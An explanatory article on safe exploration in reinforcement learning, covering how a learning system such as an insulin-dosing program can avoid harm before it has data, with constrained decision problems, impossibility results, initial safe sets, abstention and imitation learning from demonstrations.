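# Safe first data: how a learning system can start acting before anything is known about its safety

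## Why the first data are the dangerous ones

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a machine learn by acting while keeping it from doing serious harm before it has learned. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, observes the results and shifts towards the actions that turned out well. The problem is serious wherever the system tries its actions on something they could damage or injure, such as a robot arm or a patient.

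An insulin pump for type 1 diabetes uses a sensor to read the patient's blood glucose and a control program to set the infusion rate. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages the heart, kidneys and blood vessels over the years, while too much can lower it enough to put the patient in a coma the same day. Patients respond differently to the same dose, and exercise changes the response. If the program starts with no records of a new patient and no built-in dosing rules, it can learn which doses are too large only by giving doses. It can use the results of earlier doses to choose later ones, but it has to choose the first without any data.

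Deng, Arao and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation*, set up the dosing task in the standard form, which supplies most of the vocabulary. The *state* is what the program knows about the situation, here the last five glucose readings. The *action* is the infusion rate. A *policy* is the rule that says which action to take in each state, and the *reward* is a score for the result. Their reward is highest at a glucose level of 120 mg/dl. Between 80 and 180 it is

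$$r_t=-\left(\frac{G_t-120}{120}\right)^2,$$

so a reading of 150 scores about −0.06. Any reading outside that range scores −10.

A reading of 185 therefore scores exactly as badly as a reading of 40, though only the low one is an emergency. The reward in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* has the same flat floor, at −1 for everything under 70 and everything from 220 up. A designer can tinker with the numbers, but many researchers prefer to take harm out of the reward and count it separately, as a *cost* with a limit of its own. This gives the constrained decision problem, which Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, write as

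$$\max_{\pi}\ J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d.$$

Here $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected total reward from a run under policy $\pi$, $J_c(\pi)$ is the expected total cost, and $d$ is the cost budget. Most versions also discount later rewards and costs a little. This setup is called a constrained Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

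For the pump, suppose a run lasts one day, each minute with glucose below 70 mg/dl has a cost of 1, and $d$ is 30. Good controllers leave patients below 70 for about 30 minutes a day. In a small randomised trial described in *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, patients spent 1.9% of the time below 70 with a neural-network controller, or about 27 minutes a day, and 1.8% with an established method.

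The program cannot compute the best policy within the budget because this patient's response to insulin is unknown. It has to *explore*, which means taking actions whose results are uncertain in order to learn from them. Exploring reduces reward, and *regret* measures how much worse the learner did than a reference policy over the same period. The reference is usually the best policy within the budget and sometimes a human expert. Some regret is acceptable in a new system. Exceeding the budget is more serious, but researchers mean different things when they say that a learner keeps to it.

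### Three demands that are easy to confuse

The weakest safety requirement is that the system's final policy keep harm within a set limit. That is enough if training happens in a simulator, but not if it happens on people, because the usual algorithms go through unsafe policies before they reach a safe one. They penalize harm, raising the penalty after a violation and lowering it when harm is below the limit, so the penalty can respond only to harm that has already occurred.

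*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows this problem in language models, where human ratings of helpfulness supply the reward and harmlessness is the constraint. In its experiments, a standard method ended up closer to the best achievable reward but repeatedly crossed the safety limit during training. The paper's own method started from a policy already known to be safe and stayed within the limit throughout. The paper also applies the safety requirement to the slightly altered policies that some training methods run only to take measurements, because people see their output too.

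A second possible demand is low average harm during learning, but whether this protects the patient depends on how the harm is averaged. Suppose the limit is 30 minutes a day below 70, and the pump alternates between leaving the patient below 70 for an hour one day and not at all the next. The patient is 30 minutes over the limit, then 30 minutes under it, so the violations add up to zero. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) showed that this is a practical concern. On a randomly generated test problem, the standard algorithm, which adjusts a penalty for violations as it learns, swung back and forth across the limit for as long as they ran it, while its average looked fine.

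The remedy is to add up only the excesses, so that a good day cannot offset a bad one. Müller and colleagues proved that for their algorithm this stricter total grows no faster than $K^{0.93}$, where $K$ is the number of episodes (separate runs, such as days). The average excess per episode must therefore shrink towards zero, but the guarantee is weak, because the bound on that average, $K^{0.93}/K$, halves only when $K$ grows about twenty-thousandfold. In simulation, the algorithm did better than this bound with hand-tuned settings. In *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, Zuo, Wang and He (2026) have since tightened the bound to a total that hardly grows, however long learning continues. They had in mind tasks like automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches can do irreversible harm.

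Even so, the first episode can be dangerous for a patient. Both algorithms start by choosing every available action with equal probability, with the penalty for harm set to zero. On the pump, that makes the highest infusion rate as likely as the lowest. A bound on the total excess does not limit when the excess occurs, so most of it can occur in the first week.

Totals also don't show how harm clusters. The pump loses the same 30 points for six separate five-minute dips as for one unbroken half-hour. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) proposes also tracking the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps. Its example compares two paths with similar total costs, one with eight unsafe steps in a row and the other with three.

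The strictest requirement is that the system never commits a violation, starting with its first action. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presents a set of toy test problems, including one in which a robot that is not waterproof has to cross an island without ever touching the water, even while it is learning. The robot is continuously told its distance to the water, which makes the task much easier than dosing insulin, because insulin takes time to affect the glucose readings.

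This demand can be written down in several ways. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes a cap on the total cost of a run, a ban on certain states and a cap on the cost of every single step, all of which must hold during training as well. A cost limit can apply to the *expected* cost or, as in one formulation in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), to the actual cost with probability 1. "Zero violation" in a paper's title or abstract often means only that the expected cost of each episode stays within budget, so a single episode can still exceed it.

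A tiny limit on the expected number of unsafe steps is closer than it looks to a limit on the chance of any unsafe step. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a conversion. Over $T+1$ steps, each unsafe step adds $1-\frac{\delta}{T+1}$ to a total, and each safe step subtracts $\frac{\delta}{T+1}$. Without discounting, the total equals the number of unsafe steps minus $\delta$. If the expected total is at most zero, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most $\delta$, and so is the chance of even one unsafe step. The pump therefore has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of a dangerous low in a month if the expected number of dangerous readings that month is at most 0.001.

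The cold-start problem arises in full only when a learner must avoid violations at every step. If only the final policy must be safe, the learner can reach it after any number of early disasters. If only average harm is limited, the learner can bring the average down by behaving well for long enough. In both cases, it can learn from its own data, including data from its mistakes. A limit that holds at every step applies to the first action, when the learner has no data of its own. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that in their setting, if both the costs and the workings of the environment are unknown, a learner cannot tell that an action is unsafe without trying it at least once. No algorithm can avoid this without some further assumption.

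### Why ordinary learning algorithms ignore the problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a survey of practical research problems about accidents in machine learning, brought safe exploration into the AI safety agenda, though the subject was already well studied in robotics and control. The survey points out that common exploration rules do nothing to avoid danger. Epsilon-greedy occasionally takes a random action. R-max assigns the highest possible reward to every action it has not yet tried enough, so that the learner tries it. On an insulin pump, R-max would favor the maximum infusion rate because nobody has tried it on this patient.

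These rules have sound mathematical guarantees, but the guarantees assume that any error can be made good later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) finds this assumption in nearly all of learning theory. The assumption rules out catastrophes, meaning any harm, large or small, that later good behaviour cannot undo.

The assumption comes in several forms. Often the environment resets after each episode, as a video game does when the player loses, but patients cannot be reset. Elsewhere the theory requires that the learner can get from any state to any other, a property called ergodicity. This fails for a robot helicopter, which cannot fly again on its own after a crash. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, complained that authors present ergodicity as a harmless technicality when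 most physical systems would break long before a learner had explored them.

Assuming that losses are bounded also makes an early disaster count for little, though less visibly. If a learner can lose at most 1 unit of reward per day, a disastrous first day adds at most 0.001 to its average regret over a thousand days, and an algorithm whose average regret goes to zero counts as a success. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) instead score the learner by the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. With 999 perfect days and one certain catastrophe, the average of these chances is 0.999 and the product is 0.

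The least obvious form of this problem is in how some papers define regret. They compare the learner with the reference policy only in the states the learner has reached. Once the learner reaches a hopeless state, where every action is equally bad, it adds no further regret, because the reference policy could do no better there.

The theorists' approach is reasonable in a game or a simulator, where errors are recoverable and trying everything is a fine way to learn. It becomes dangerous when someone uses an algorithm with such a guarantee to control a pump, where some errors can't be undone.

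### Two kinds of bound

Nearly all methods that try to protect the early actions need a way to judge an action before taking it. Two mathematical tools are often used for this.

A *Lipschitz bound* is a known limit on how fast an outcome can change as the situation or action changes. It lets a learner reason from something it has tried to something close by. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an overnight rate of 1 unit an hour left the patient's lowest reading at 110, that the sensor is off by at most 10, and that each extra unit an hour can lower the reading by at most 60. Then a rate of 1.5 units an hour cannot take the patient below 110 − 10 − 30 = 70, and the program can accept it untried. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) states the rule in general form: an untried point $x$ is safe if some tested point $z$ satisfies

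$$q(z)-\epsilon-L\,d(x,z)\ge 0,$$

where $q(z)$ is the safety margin at the tested point, $\epsilon$ the error, $L$ the Lipschitz bound and $d(x,z)$ the distance between the two points. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) uses the same reasoning to keep a learner out of unsafe states altogether. Everything hangs on $L$. If an extra unit could really lower this patient's glucose by 100, the "safe" rate of 1.5 might take the reading down to 50.

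A *confidence bound* says how far the truth may lie from the average of the data so far. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a typical one. After $N$ tries of an action in a given state at a given time of day, its true cost lies, with high probability, within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(HSAK/\delta)}{\max\{1,N\}}}$$

of the observed average. $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $S$ the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $K$ the number of episodes, and $\delta$ sets the permitted chance of error. For a pump with 24 hourly decisions, 10 glucose levels, 5 possible rates, a year of daily episodes and $\delta=0.05$, the half-width is about 4 with no data. Costs in this setting run from 0 to 1, so at that point the bound says nothing. It takes 16 tries of the same rate, at the same hour and glucose level, to get the half-width down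 to 1, and 1,600 to get it to 0.1.

How a learner uses that width matters as much as the width itself. The algorithms of Müller and of Zuo treat uncertainty optimistically, so an untried action looks safer than the data warrant and the learner tries it. Yu and colleagues instead add the width to the estimated cost. This is *pessimism*, which means judging an action by the worst outcome still consistent with the evidence. Pessimism protects the patient, but on the first day the evidence can't rule out disaster at any dose, so a purely pessimistic pump would reject every dose. Yu and colleagues therefore have to give their algorithm a policy already known to be safe, along with its expected cost.

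In practice, a learning system starts from demonstrations and past records, training in a simulator, or settings already known to be safe. It may also start with a fallback policy that can take over, people who supervise its first actions, or a small deployment that expands in stages.

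## What has to be assumed before the first action

### Heaven or Hell

In what Plaut and colleagues call the "Heaven or Hell" problem, a learner must choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward on every later step, the other to low reward, and the learner cannot reverse its choice. No algorithm can guarantee a good result.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses two mirror-image environments. In the original, action *a* gives a reward of 1 per step and changes nothing, while action *b* sends the learner to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the mirror image, the two actions are swapped. Before its first action the learner has seen nothing that differs between the environments, so it chooses *a* with the same probability $p$ in both. It therefore enters the trap on its first step with probability $1-p$ in the original and $p$ in the mirror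 image. One of these probabilities is at least 1/2, so over $T$ steps the learner loses an average of about $T/2$ or more in at least one of the environments. More computing power can't reduce this loss, because the learner has no observations that would tell it which environment it is in.

Only learners that act face this difficulty, because a predictor can guess wrong and still see the right answer afterwards. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, an early mathematical account of general learning agents, bounds how many more errors a very general predictor makes than a fully informed one. The bound depends only on the complexity of the data source and the number of errors the fully informed predictor makes. For a learner that acts, complexity alone gives no useful bound. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives the example of HeavenHell, a world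 in which the first action decides whether all later rewards are 1 or 0. The rule is very simple, but the learner can't know in advance which action leads to which reward.

If the learner also has a third action that is harmless but mediocre, it can stay out of Hell forever by repeating that action, but then it never reaches Heaven. The learner can do better only if the harmless action gives it some information about the other two.

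### A safe place to start, and a way out of it

Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, formalize what a learner must assume before its first action. In each round the learner picks an action $a$, and an unknown function $f^*(a)$ must be zero or below. The learner then gets a noisy reading of $f^*(a)$. It knows a family of functions that contains $f^*$, and it discards functions as the readings rule them out. It may take an action only if that action is safe under every remaining function. It has no readings in the first round, so it needs an initial safe set, meaning actions that are safe under every function in the family.

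Other papers also assume that something is known to be safe at the start. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) requires at least one control setting known to be safe and states that safe learning cannot begin without one. In *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (2022), Huang, Yang and Liang say that a learner with no information cannot achieve zero violation, and they assume a baseline policy whose expected cost is below the limit by a known margin.

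An initial safe set is useless if trying its actions reveals nothing about which other actions are safe. Suppose that an action of size $a$ causes harm $f\cdot a$, where $f$ is unknown but at most 1, and that the limit on harm is 0.5. Every size from 0 to 0.5 is then known to be safe from the outset. If the learner tries 0.5 and measures a harm of 0.1, it can infer that $f$ is 0.2 and that every size up to 2.5 is safe. But in Sridharan and Yoo's counterexample, the limit is zero and $f$ may be positive or negative. The only action known to be safe is then 0, which causes no harm whatever $f$ is, so the learner learns nothing about $f$ by repeating it.

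They prove that the same thing can happen with larger safe sets. Suppose a set of actions has these properties:

- Every action in the set is safe.
- For every action outside the set, some function in the family makes that action unsafe and yet agrees exactly with $f^*$ everywhere inside the set.
- Every action in the set is worse than the best safe action by at least $c$.

Then any learner that must stay safe in every round has regret of at least $cT$ over $T$ rounds. The proof assumes that the learner knows the whole set from the start, and knows $f^*$ exactly inside it. This knowledge can only help, but the learner still cannot show that any action outside the set is safe.

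A learner can leave the starting set because the family of functions chosen by the designer connects measurements inside the set with harm outside it. If the family is too wide, the learner stays in the starting set, and if it excludes the true function, the learner can take dangerous actions despite having a proof that they are safe. The size of the starting set also matters. For constraints that are linear in $d$ dimensions, with every action within distance $r$ of zero safe at the start, Sridharan and Yoo's bound on regret grows roughly as $(d/r)\sqrt{T}$, so halving the radius roughly doubles the bound.

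### One control and two unknown numbers

A small control problem shows how much a learner needs to know. Let a position follow

$$x' = a\,x + b\,u,$$

where $x$ is the present position, $u$ is the control and $x'$ is the next position. The position could be a room's temperature, measured from its target, and the control the setting of a heating and cooling unit. The safe range is −1 to 1, the position is now 0.95, and $a$ lies somewhere between 0.8 and 1.2.

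If $b$ lies between 0.5 and 1.5, the learner has to push the position down, neither too weakly nor too hard. The push is weakest against the drift when $a=1.2$ and $b=0.5$, and strongest when $a=0.8$ and $b=1.5$:

$$1.14+0.5u\le 1 \ \Rightarrow\ u\le -0.28,\qquad 0.76+1.5u\ge -1\ \Rightarrow\ u\ge -1.17.$$

Any control from about −1.17 to −0.28 is therefore safe in every case.

Now suppose that the sign of $b$ is unknown, so that $b$ lies between −1.5 and 1.5. A negative control pushes the position up if $b$ is negative, and a positive control pushes it up if $b$ is positive. A control of zero lets the position drift, possibly to 1.14. No control is safe in every case, so the learner has no safe way to find out the sign of $b$, which is all it would need to know.

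At position 0 the same ignorance is harmless. A control of 0.1 moves the position to $0.1b$, which is between −0.15 and 0.15. If there is no noise, this one step reveals $b$, including its sign. So how much a learner must know in advance depends on where it starts.

Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, study this system with random noise added at every step. They observe that without prior knowledge of $a$ and $b$, no first action is safe for all possible values. Their system starts at 0, though, where a control of 0 is safe for one step whatever $a$ and $b$ are. Strictly, the problem arises at the next step, after the noise has moved the position.

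The learner is assumed to know a range for $a$ and a range for $b$, both entirely above zero, and to have a starting controller that keeps the expected next position within the limits by a small margin. In the example with $b$ between 0.5 and 1.5, the rule $u=-0.8x$ is such a controller. It multiplies the position by $a-0.8b$, which lies between −0.4 and 0.8, so the position shrinks towards zero. It would keep the position within the limits even if noise added or subtracted up to 0.2 at each step.

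The starting controller is the more important assumption. Schiffer and Janson show that a learner given one no longer needs ranges that lie above zero. It can run the controller with slight variations for $\log^{10}T$ steps and estimate $a$ and $b$ from the results. This holds only in the limit of very long runs. With natural logarithms, a run of a million steps would need a warm-up of about 250 billion steps, and the warm-up is shorter than the run only beyond about $3\times10^{15}$ steps. In practice, someone has to supply both the controller and the ranges.

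Once the starting assumptions are made, the rest of the problem is comparatively easy. When the noise is large enough, Schiffer and Janson's learner has regret that grows as $\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, and no faster learning rate is possible even without a safety limit.

An engineer can sometimes derive a safe set from the assumed dynamics. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) suggests sampling many possible versions of the dynamics and finding one energy-like function that decreases under all of them, so that the system cannot leave a region around its resting point. If the real system behaves unlike any of the sampled versions, this initial safe set may not be safe.

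### Learning with the option to abstain

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) assumes that the learner has a harmless action in every situation. The learner already has a policy that works on familiar inputs and behaves unpredictably on others. In each round, the learner receives an input described by $n$ numbers and either commits, which runs the policy, or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0 and reveals nothing about what committing would have earned. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount.

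The most familiar input is at the origin, where committing is beneficial, and distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar an input is. The reward for committing changes by at most $L$ per unit of that distance (a Lipschitz bound), so the learner can judge the risk of an input before trying anything similar.

Two impossibility theorems show the need for caution and its limits. One concerns learners that commit in the first round regardless of the input, as standard algorithms do when they try every option once. Suppose the reward for committing on input $x$ is $1-L\lVert x\rVert$, where $\lVert x\rVert$ is the distance from the origin. The regret from the first round is then at least $L\lVert x_1\rVert-1$. If the average distance of inputs from the origin is infinite, so is the expected regret.

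The average distance of inputs can be infinite even though every input lies at a finite distance. This happens, for instance, if one input in ten lies beyond distance 10, one in a hundred beyond 100, and so on without end. Many real inputs, such as readings from a sensor with a fixed range, cannot be distributed this way, so a blind first commit on them has a finite expected loss, though that loss can still be unacceptably large.

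The other theorem concerns a world in which every input is unfamiliar. Suppose there are $T$ rounds and every input is at distance $T$ from the origin. Committing might earn 1 everywhere, or it might earn $1-L\lVert x\rVert$. Both possibilities give the same reward at the origin. As in Heaven or Hell, abstaining is safe but yields no information, so the learner cannot tell the two apart until it commits. With $T=1000$ and $L=1$, a single commit loses 999 if the bad possibility is true, and abstaining throughout forgoes 1000 if the good one is. If the two are equally likely, the learner's expected regret is about 500 whether it commits or not. Regret therefore grows in proportion to $T$ for every algorithm.

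Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm works as follows:

1. It draws a ball of radius $\ln T$ around the origin and abstains on every input outside it.
2. It divides the ball into small cubes.
3. When an input falls in a cube, it commits, records the reward and updates the average for that cube.
4. It stops committing in a cube for good once even the most favorable reading of the data puts the reward below zero.

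Inside the ball, the algorithm commits until the evidence of harm is clear. The Lipschitz bound limits how much each commit can lose. In a run of a million rounds with $L=1$, the ball has a radius of about 14, so no commit inside it can lose much more than 14. Liaw and Plaut count such losses as bad but not catastrophic. They acknowledge that any single error in their model stops being catastrophic if the run is long enough, which is not true of a death.

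Their bound on expected regret, for inputs drawn independently from a fixed distribution, is of the order

$$T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1}+T\,\Pr\big(\lVert x\rVert\ge\ln T\big).$$

The last term comes from abstaining outside the ball, and the first from learning inside it. The first term worsens quickly with the dimension $n$ because the learner has to judge each cube using only data from that cube. For a million rounds, the algorithm uses about 2,800 cubes if one number describes an input, and about $6\times10^{16}$ if ten do, in which case most cubes would never receive an input.

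Even in one dimension, the guarantee is uninformative until the run is very long. Ignoring constants, the first term for a million rounds is about 1.9 million, while a learner that always abstained would have a regret of at most one million. The algorithm also needs to know the amount of noise, the length of the run and $L$. Liaw and Plaut have shown that careful learning without a supervisor is possible in principle, but the bound is no practical help for modern AI systems, whose inputs take far more than ten numbers to describe.

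### An agent that has to try everything

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) call an agent with an unlimited life asymptotically optimal if its expected future reward approaches the best achievable from wherever it has ended up. This is a modest standard, since even an agent stuck in a trap meets it.

The theorem covers agents guaranteed to meet this standard in every computable environment, meaning every world that a computer program could simulate. With probability 1, such an agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated, provided that the true environment satisfies a condition called No Heaven, under which no course of action leads towards the maximum reward on practically every step forever.

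"Incapacitated" here has the technical meaning that, after some point, the agent stops encountering recognizable situations in which some course of action would have at least a fixed chance of destroying it. This doesn't limit a chess program, but an agent working in the physical world would be unable to do very much if it couldn't destroy itself.

The proof first shows that the agent must keep trying every course of action forever. Take any course of action, such as driving off a bridge, and suppose that the agent does it only five times in its life. Now imagine a world identical to the real one, except that doing it a sixth time brings maximum reward forever. A program could simulate that world, so the agent has to become optimal there too. But the agent never makes the sixth attempt, so it never sees a difference between the two worlds and never collects the reward in the imagined one,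 which contradicts the guarantee. The attempts therefore never stop, and if each has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 of them is below 1%.

Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker version for agents that need to become optimal only on average over time. This version covers dangers that recur with some regular frequency.

The theorem gives no date for the agent's destruction, which could be a very long way off. It also depends on a very demanding guarantee, and an agent can escape destruction by giving up that guarantee. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that does. A safe action gives a reward of ½, while another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, if that time ever comes. The agent weighs these possibilities by their probabilities, so it tries the uncertain action early. If the action still gives nothing at step 100, the agent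 is about 99% sure that it never will, and it stops trying. It might miss the higher reward forever, but leaving a question open can be sensible, as it is for a child who wonders whether he would fly if he jumped from high enough.

The result also explains why the assumption of recoverable errors is so common. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) studies an agent that repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts on it for a while. The paper proves that the agent becomes optimal in the long run, but assumes recoverability to show that regret grows more slowly than time. Cohen and colleagues show that where errors are not recoverable, this agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated, even without the No Heaven condition.

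### The ways out

Plaut and colleagues sort the assumptions that make learning possible into three kinds: errors are recoverable, the learner knows something in advance, or someone can help.

A system is often recoverable only for a while. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, whose method requires resetting the system between trials, gives the example of batch chemical reactors. An operator can often reset a reactor early in a run, but not after irreversible reactions have begun.

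The assumption can also be implicit in a method that seems to make none. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a version for learners with no known safe policy. The learner spends its first episodes finding one, and its violations stop after that. The total violation is at most the number of those early episodes times a fixed cap per episode. Anyone who uses the method assumes that the harm done during those episodes is tolerable.

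Some learning systems start with a complete list of forbidden actions, while others start with only a single safe setting, a Lipschitz bound or the sign of one number. For example, Liaw and Plaut tell their learner in advance that abstaining is safe and how fast rewards can change.

Help usually comes from a mentor, a person or system that the learner can ask for the right action. Kosoy points out that people already have the knowledge needed for any task a person can do, and that the difficulty is getting it into the machine. Someone can write it down as a formal specification or stay available while the machine learns. Seen this way, a mentor supplies prior knowledge a piece at a time. The mentor has to be right about what is dangerous, and Kosoy's proof assumes a mentor who never enters a trap.

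Most practical methods combine these assumptions. Demonstrations are help given in advance. A simulator is prior knowledge in the form of a program, and a small first deployment relies on damage at that scale being recoverable.

### Whether doing nothing is safe

Many methods have the learner do nothing when it is unsure. This works for a parked car, which stays where it is. But if the software does nothing for two seconds in a car moving at 30 metres a second, the car travels 60 metres with nobody steering. The safe response is to slow down and pull over, and the software must have the skill to do that before the emergency.

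*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes states that satisfy every safety limit now from states that also never lead to a violation later under the policy in use. The latter make up that policy's feasible set. Doing nothing is also a policy, so it is a safe default only within its own feasible set.

In the control example, suppose the position starts at 0.5 and the learner keeps the control at zero. With $a=1.2$, the position goes to 0.6, 0.72 and 0.86, then leaves the allowed range on the fourth step, at 1.04. Whether doing nothing is an acceptable default therefore depends on how soon someone or something else takes over.

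Liaw and Plaut's model does not account for harm caused by abstaining. Abstaining earns 0 on every input, and the next input does not depend on what the learner did. This fits a program that can decline to read a medical scan and leave it to a doctor, provided the doctor gets to it in time. It does not fit an insulin pump, because although stopping the pump avoids causing low blood sugar, a patient with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin at all can become dangerously ill within a day or so. Similarly, software that stops halfway through a bank transfer can leave the money debited from one account but not credited to the other.

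### Writing the assumption down

A project team can use the following checklist before the first action. Most projects will need more than one row.

| Assumption | What to write down | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are recoverable | The worst result of each available action, who can undo it and how long that takes | A reset or restoration that fails in a drill, or harm that remains after one |
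| The initial safe set is safe | The actions or settings in it, and the conditions under which people have used them without harm | A violation or near miss inside the set, or operating conditions outside those on record |
| Results carry over to untried actions | The Lipschitz bound or family of models, and where it came from | Two similar actions whose results differ by more than the bound allows, or data that no model in the family fits |
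| Unknown quantities lie in a known range | The range of each quantity, including its sign | An estimate outside the range, or a response in the wrong direction |
| The default action is safe | Every state in which the system may resort to it, and the longest wait before someone takes over | A simulation or drill in which the system crosses a limit before the takeover |
| Someone can help | Who answers, how fast, and which dangers they can recognize | Late answers, or a helper who approves a hazard planted as a test |

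For each row that applies, the team should also ask whether the warning would come before the harm or would be the harm. In the control example, a response in the wrong direction shows that the learner had the sign of $b$ wrong. A small control at position 0 reveals this while the position is still well inside the safe range, but at 0.95 the first sign of the mistake is the position leaving that range.

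## Learning from demonstrations and past records

A hospital that wants to try a learning insulin pump usually has years of records in which nurses and older pumps set the dose. The pump's program can use these records in three ways. It can copy the recorded decisions, which is called *behavioural cloning*. It can fit a model of how glucose responds to insulin and use that model to plan its own doses. Or it can learn which states are safe and stay within them while it explores. With any of these methods, the program doesn't have to start without data, but the method works only if the records cover the situations the program encounters, which depend partly on its own decisions.

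### How small copying errors add up

Behavioural cloning treats every recorded moment as a training example, with the state as the input and the demonstrator's action as the target output. Suppose the resulting policy has an independent 1% chance of error at each step. The chance of completing 50 steps without an error is $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%. In the other 40% of runs, the policy makes at least one error and ends up in a state the demonstrator never visited, where it has no examples to follow.

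If it never finds its way back, it spends an average of 11 of the 50 steps off the demonstrated path. In a run of 100 steps the average is 37, so doubling the length more than triples the damage. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classical bound. If the cloned policy $\hat\pi$ errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the states that the expert policy $\pi^*$ visits, and each step costs at most 1, then over $T$ steps

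$$J_c(\hat\pi)\le J_c(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon.$$

For 50 steps and a 1% error rate, the extra cost is at most 25. This bound grows with $T^2$ because the first error can happen at any of the $T$ steps and up to $T$ bad steps can follow it. In some problems the extra cost does grow this fast.

More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer a kart in a racing game, on a track floating in space, by copying a human player. Adding laps did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and showed the program little about recovering from its own mistakes. In Super Mario Bros., a program they trained to copy an expert often got stuck against obstacles. The expert had always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the records had no examples of how to get unstuck.

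Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner first trains on the expert's runs, then acts while the system records the states it reaches. The expert labels each of those states with the right action, the learner retrains on all the data so far, and the cycle repeats. With one lap per round, the kart almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never did after 15.

DAgger replaces $T^2\epsilon$ with roughly $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ now measures error in the states the learner itself reaches. Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can correct the mistake within a step or two, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$. But if one wrong action can wreck the vehicle, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and DAgger's bound is no better than plain cloning's.

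The kart could safely fall off the track because the game put it back. Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018) point out in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* that DAgger does not guarantee safety on real hardware. The expert labels the states but never controls the system, unlike a supervisor who can take over during the run.

### What the newer theory changes

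For more than a decade, a standard argument against plain cloning was that the classical bound on its loss grows with the square of the number of steps, $T$. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that this bound is often too pessimistic. The older analysis combines two worst cases. After $n$ recorded runs, the error rate per step may still be about $1/n$, and an error rate of $\epsilon$ per step may raise the total loss by $T^2\epsilon$.

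These two worst cases need not occur together. If errors are spread evenly at 1% per step, about 40% of 50-step runs contain at least one, so training on a few whole runs is enough to expose them. If the errors are concentrated in one run in a hundred, they are much harder to detect but spoil only 1% of runs.

Foster and colleagues therefore count the runs that contain any deviation from the expert, and not the number of wrong steps. Up to the first deviation, the learner and the expert do exactly the same things, so this count comes out the same whether the expert or the learner is acting. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

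$$J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\hat\pi)\le \frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $R$ is the highest possible total reward for a run and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses among. The length of the run matters only through $R$. If every step can earn a reward, $R$ grows in proportion to the length, and so does the bound.

A pump with 10 glucose levels and 5 possible rates has $5^{10}$ possible dosing rules. With $\delta=0.05$, about 1,600 recorded days are enough to guarantee that the clone's expected reward is at most 10% of $R$ below the nurse's. A policy that errs on 1% of steps will still leave the expert's path in 40% of 50-step runs. The new result concerns how quickly the error rate falls with more records of whole runs. Foster and colleagues also prove that under these conditions no method that consults the expert during learning, including DAgger, can do better for every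 class of policies. DAgger keeps an advantage when the policy has a separate rule for each step.

In their experiments, the loss did not grow as they lengthened the runs from 50 to 500 steps, for either a simulated walking figure or an Atari game. But the expert was a neural network with the same architecture as the copy, so they knew the copy could represent it. No one can be sure of that when the expert is a nurse. If none of the available policies matches the expert exactly, the remaining error can again grow in proportion to the length of the run. The square can also return if the expert's choices are partly random.

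Predicting the next word, as language models do, is also a form of behavioural cloning. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) examines the case where the model cannot represent its source exactly. Even then, errors need not in principle grow with the length of the text, but efficient algorithms can reduce this growth only to a limited extent.

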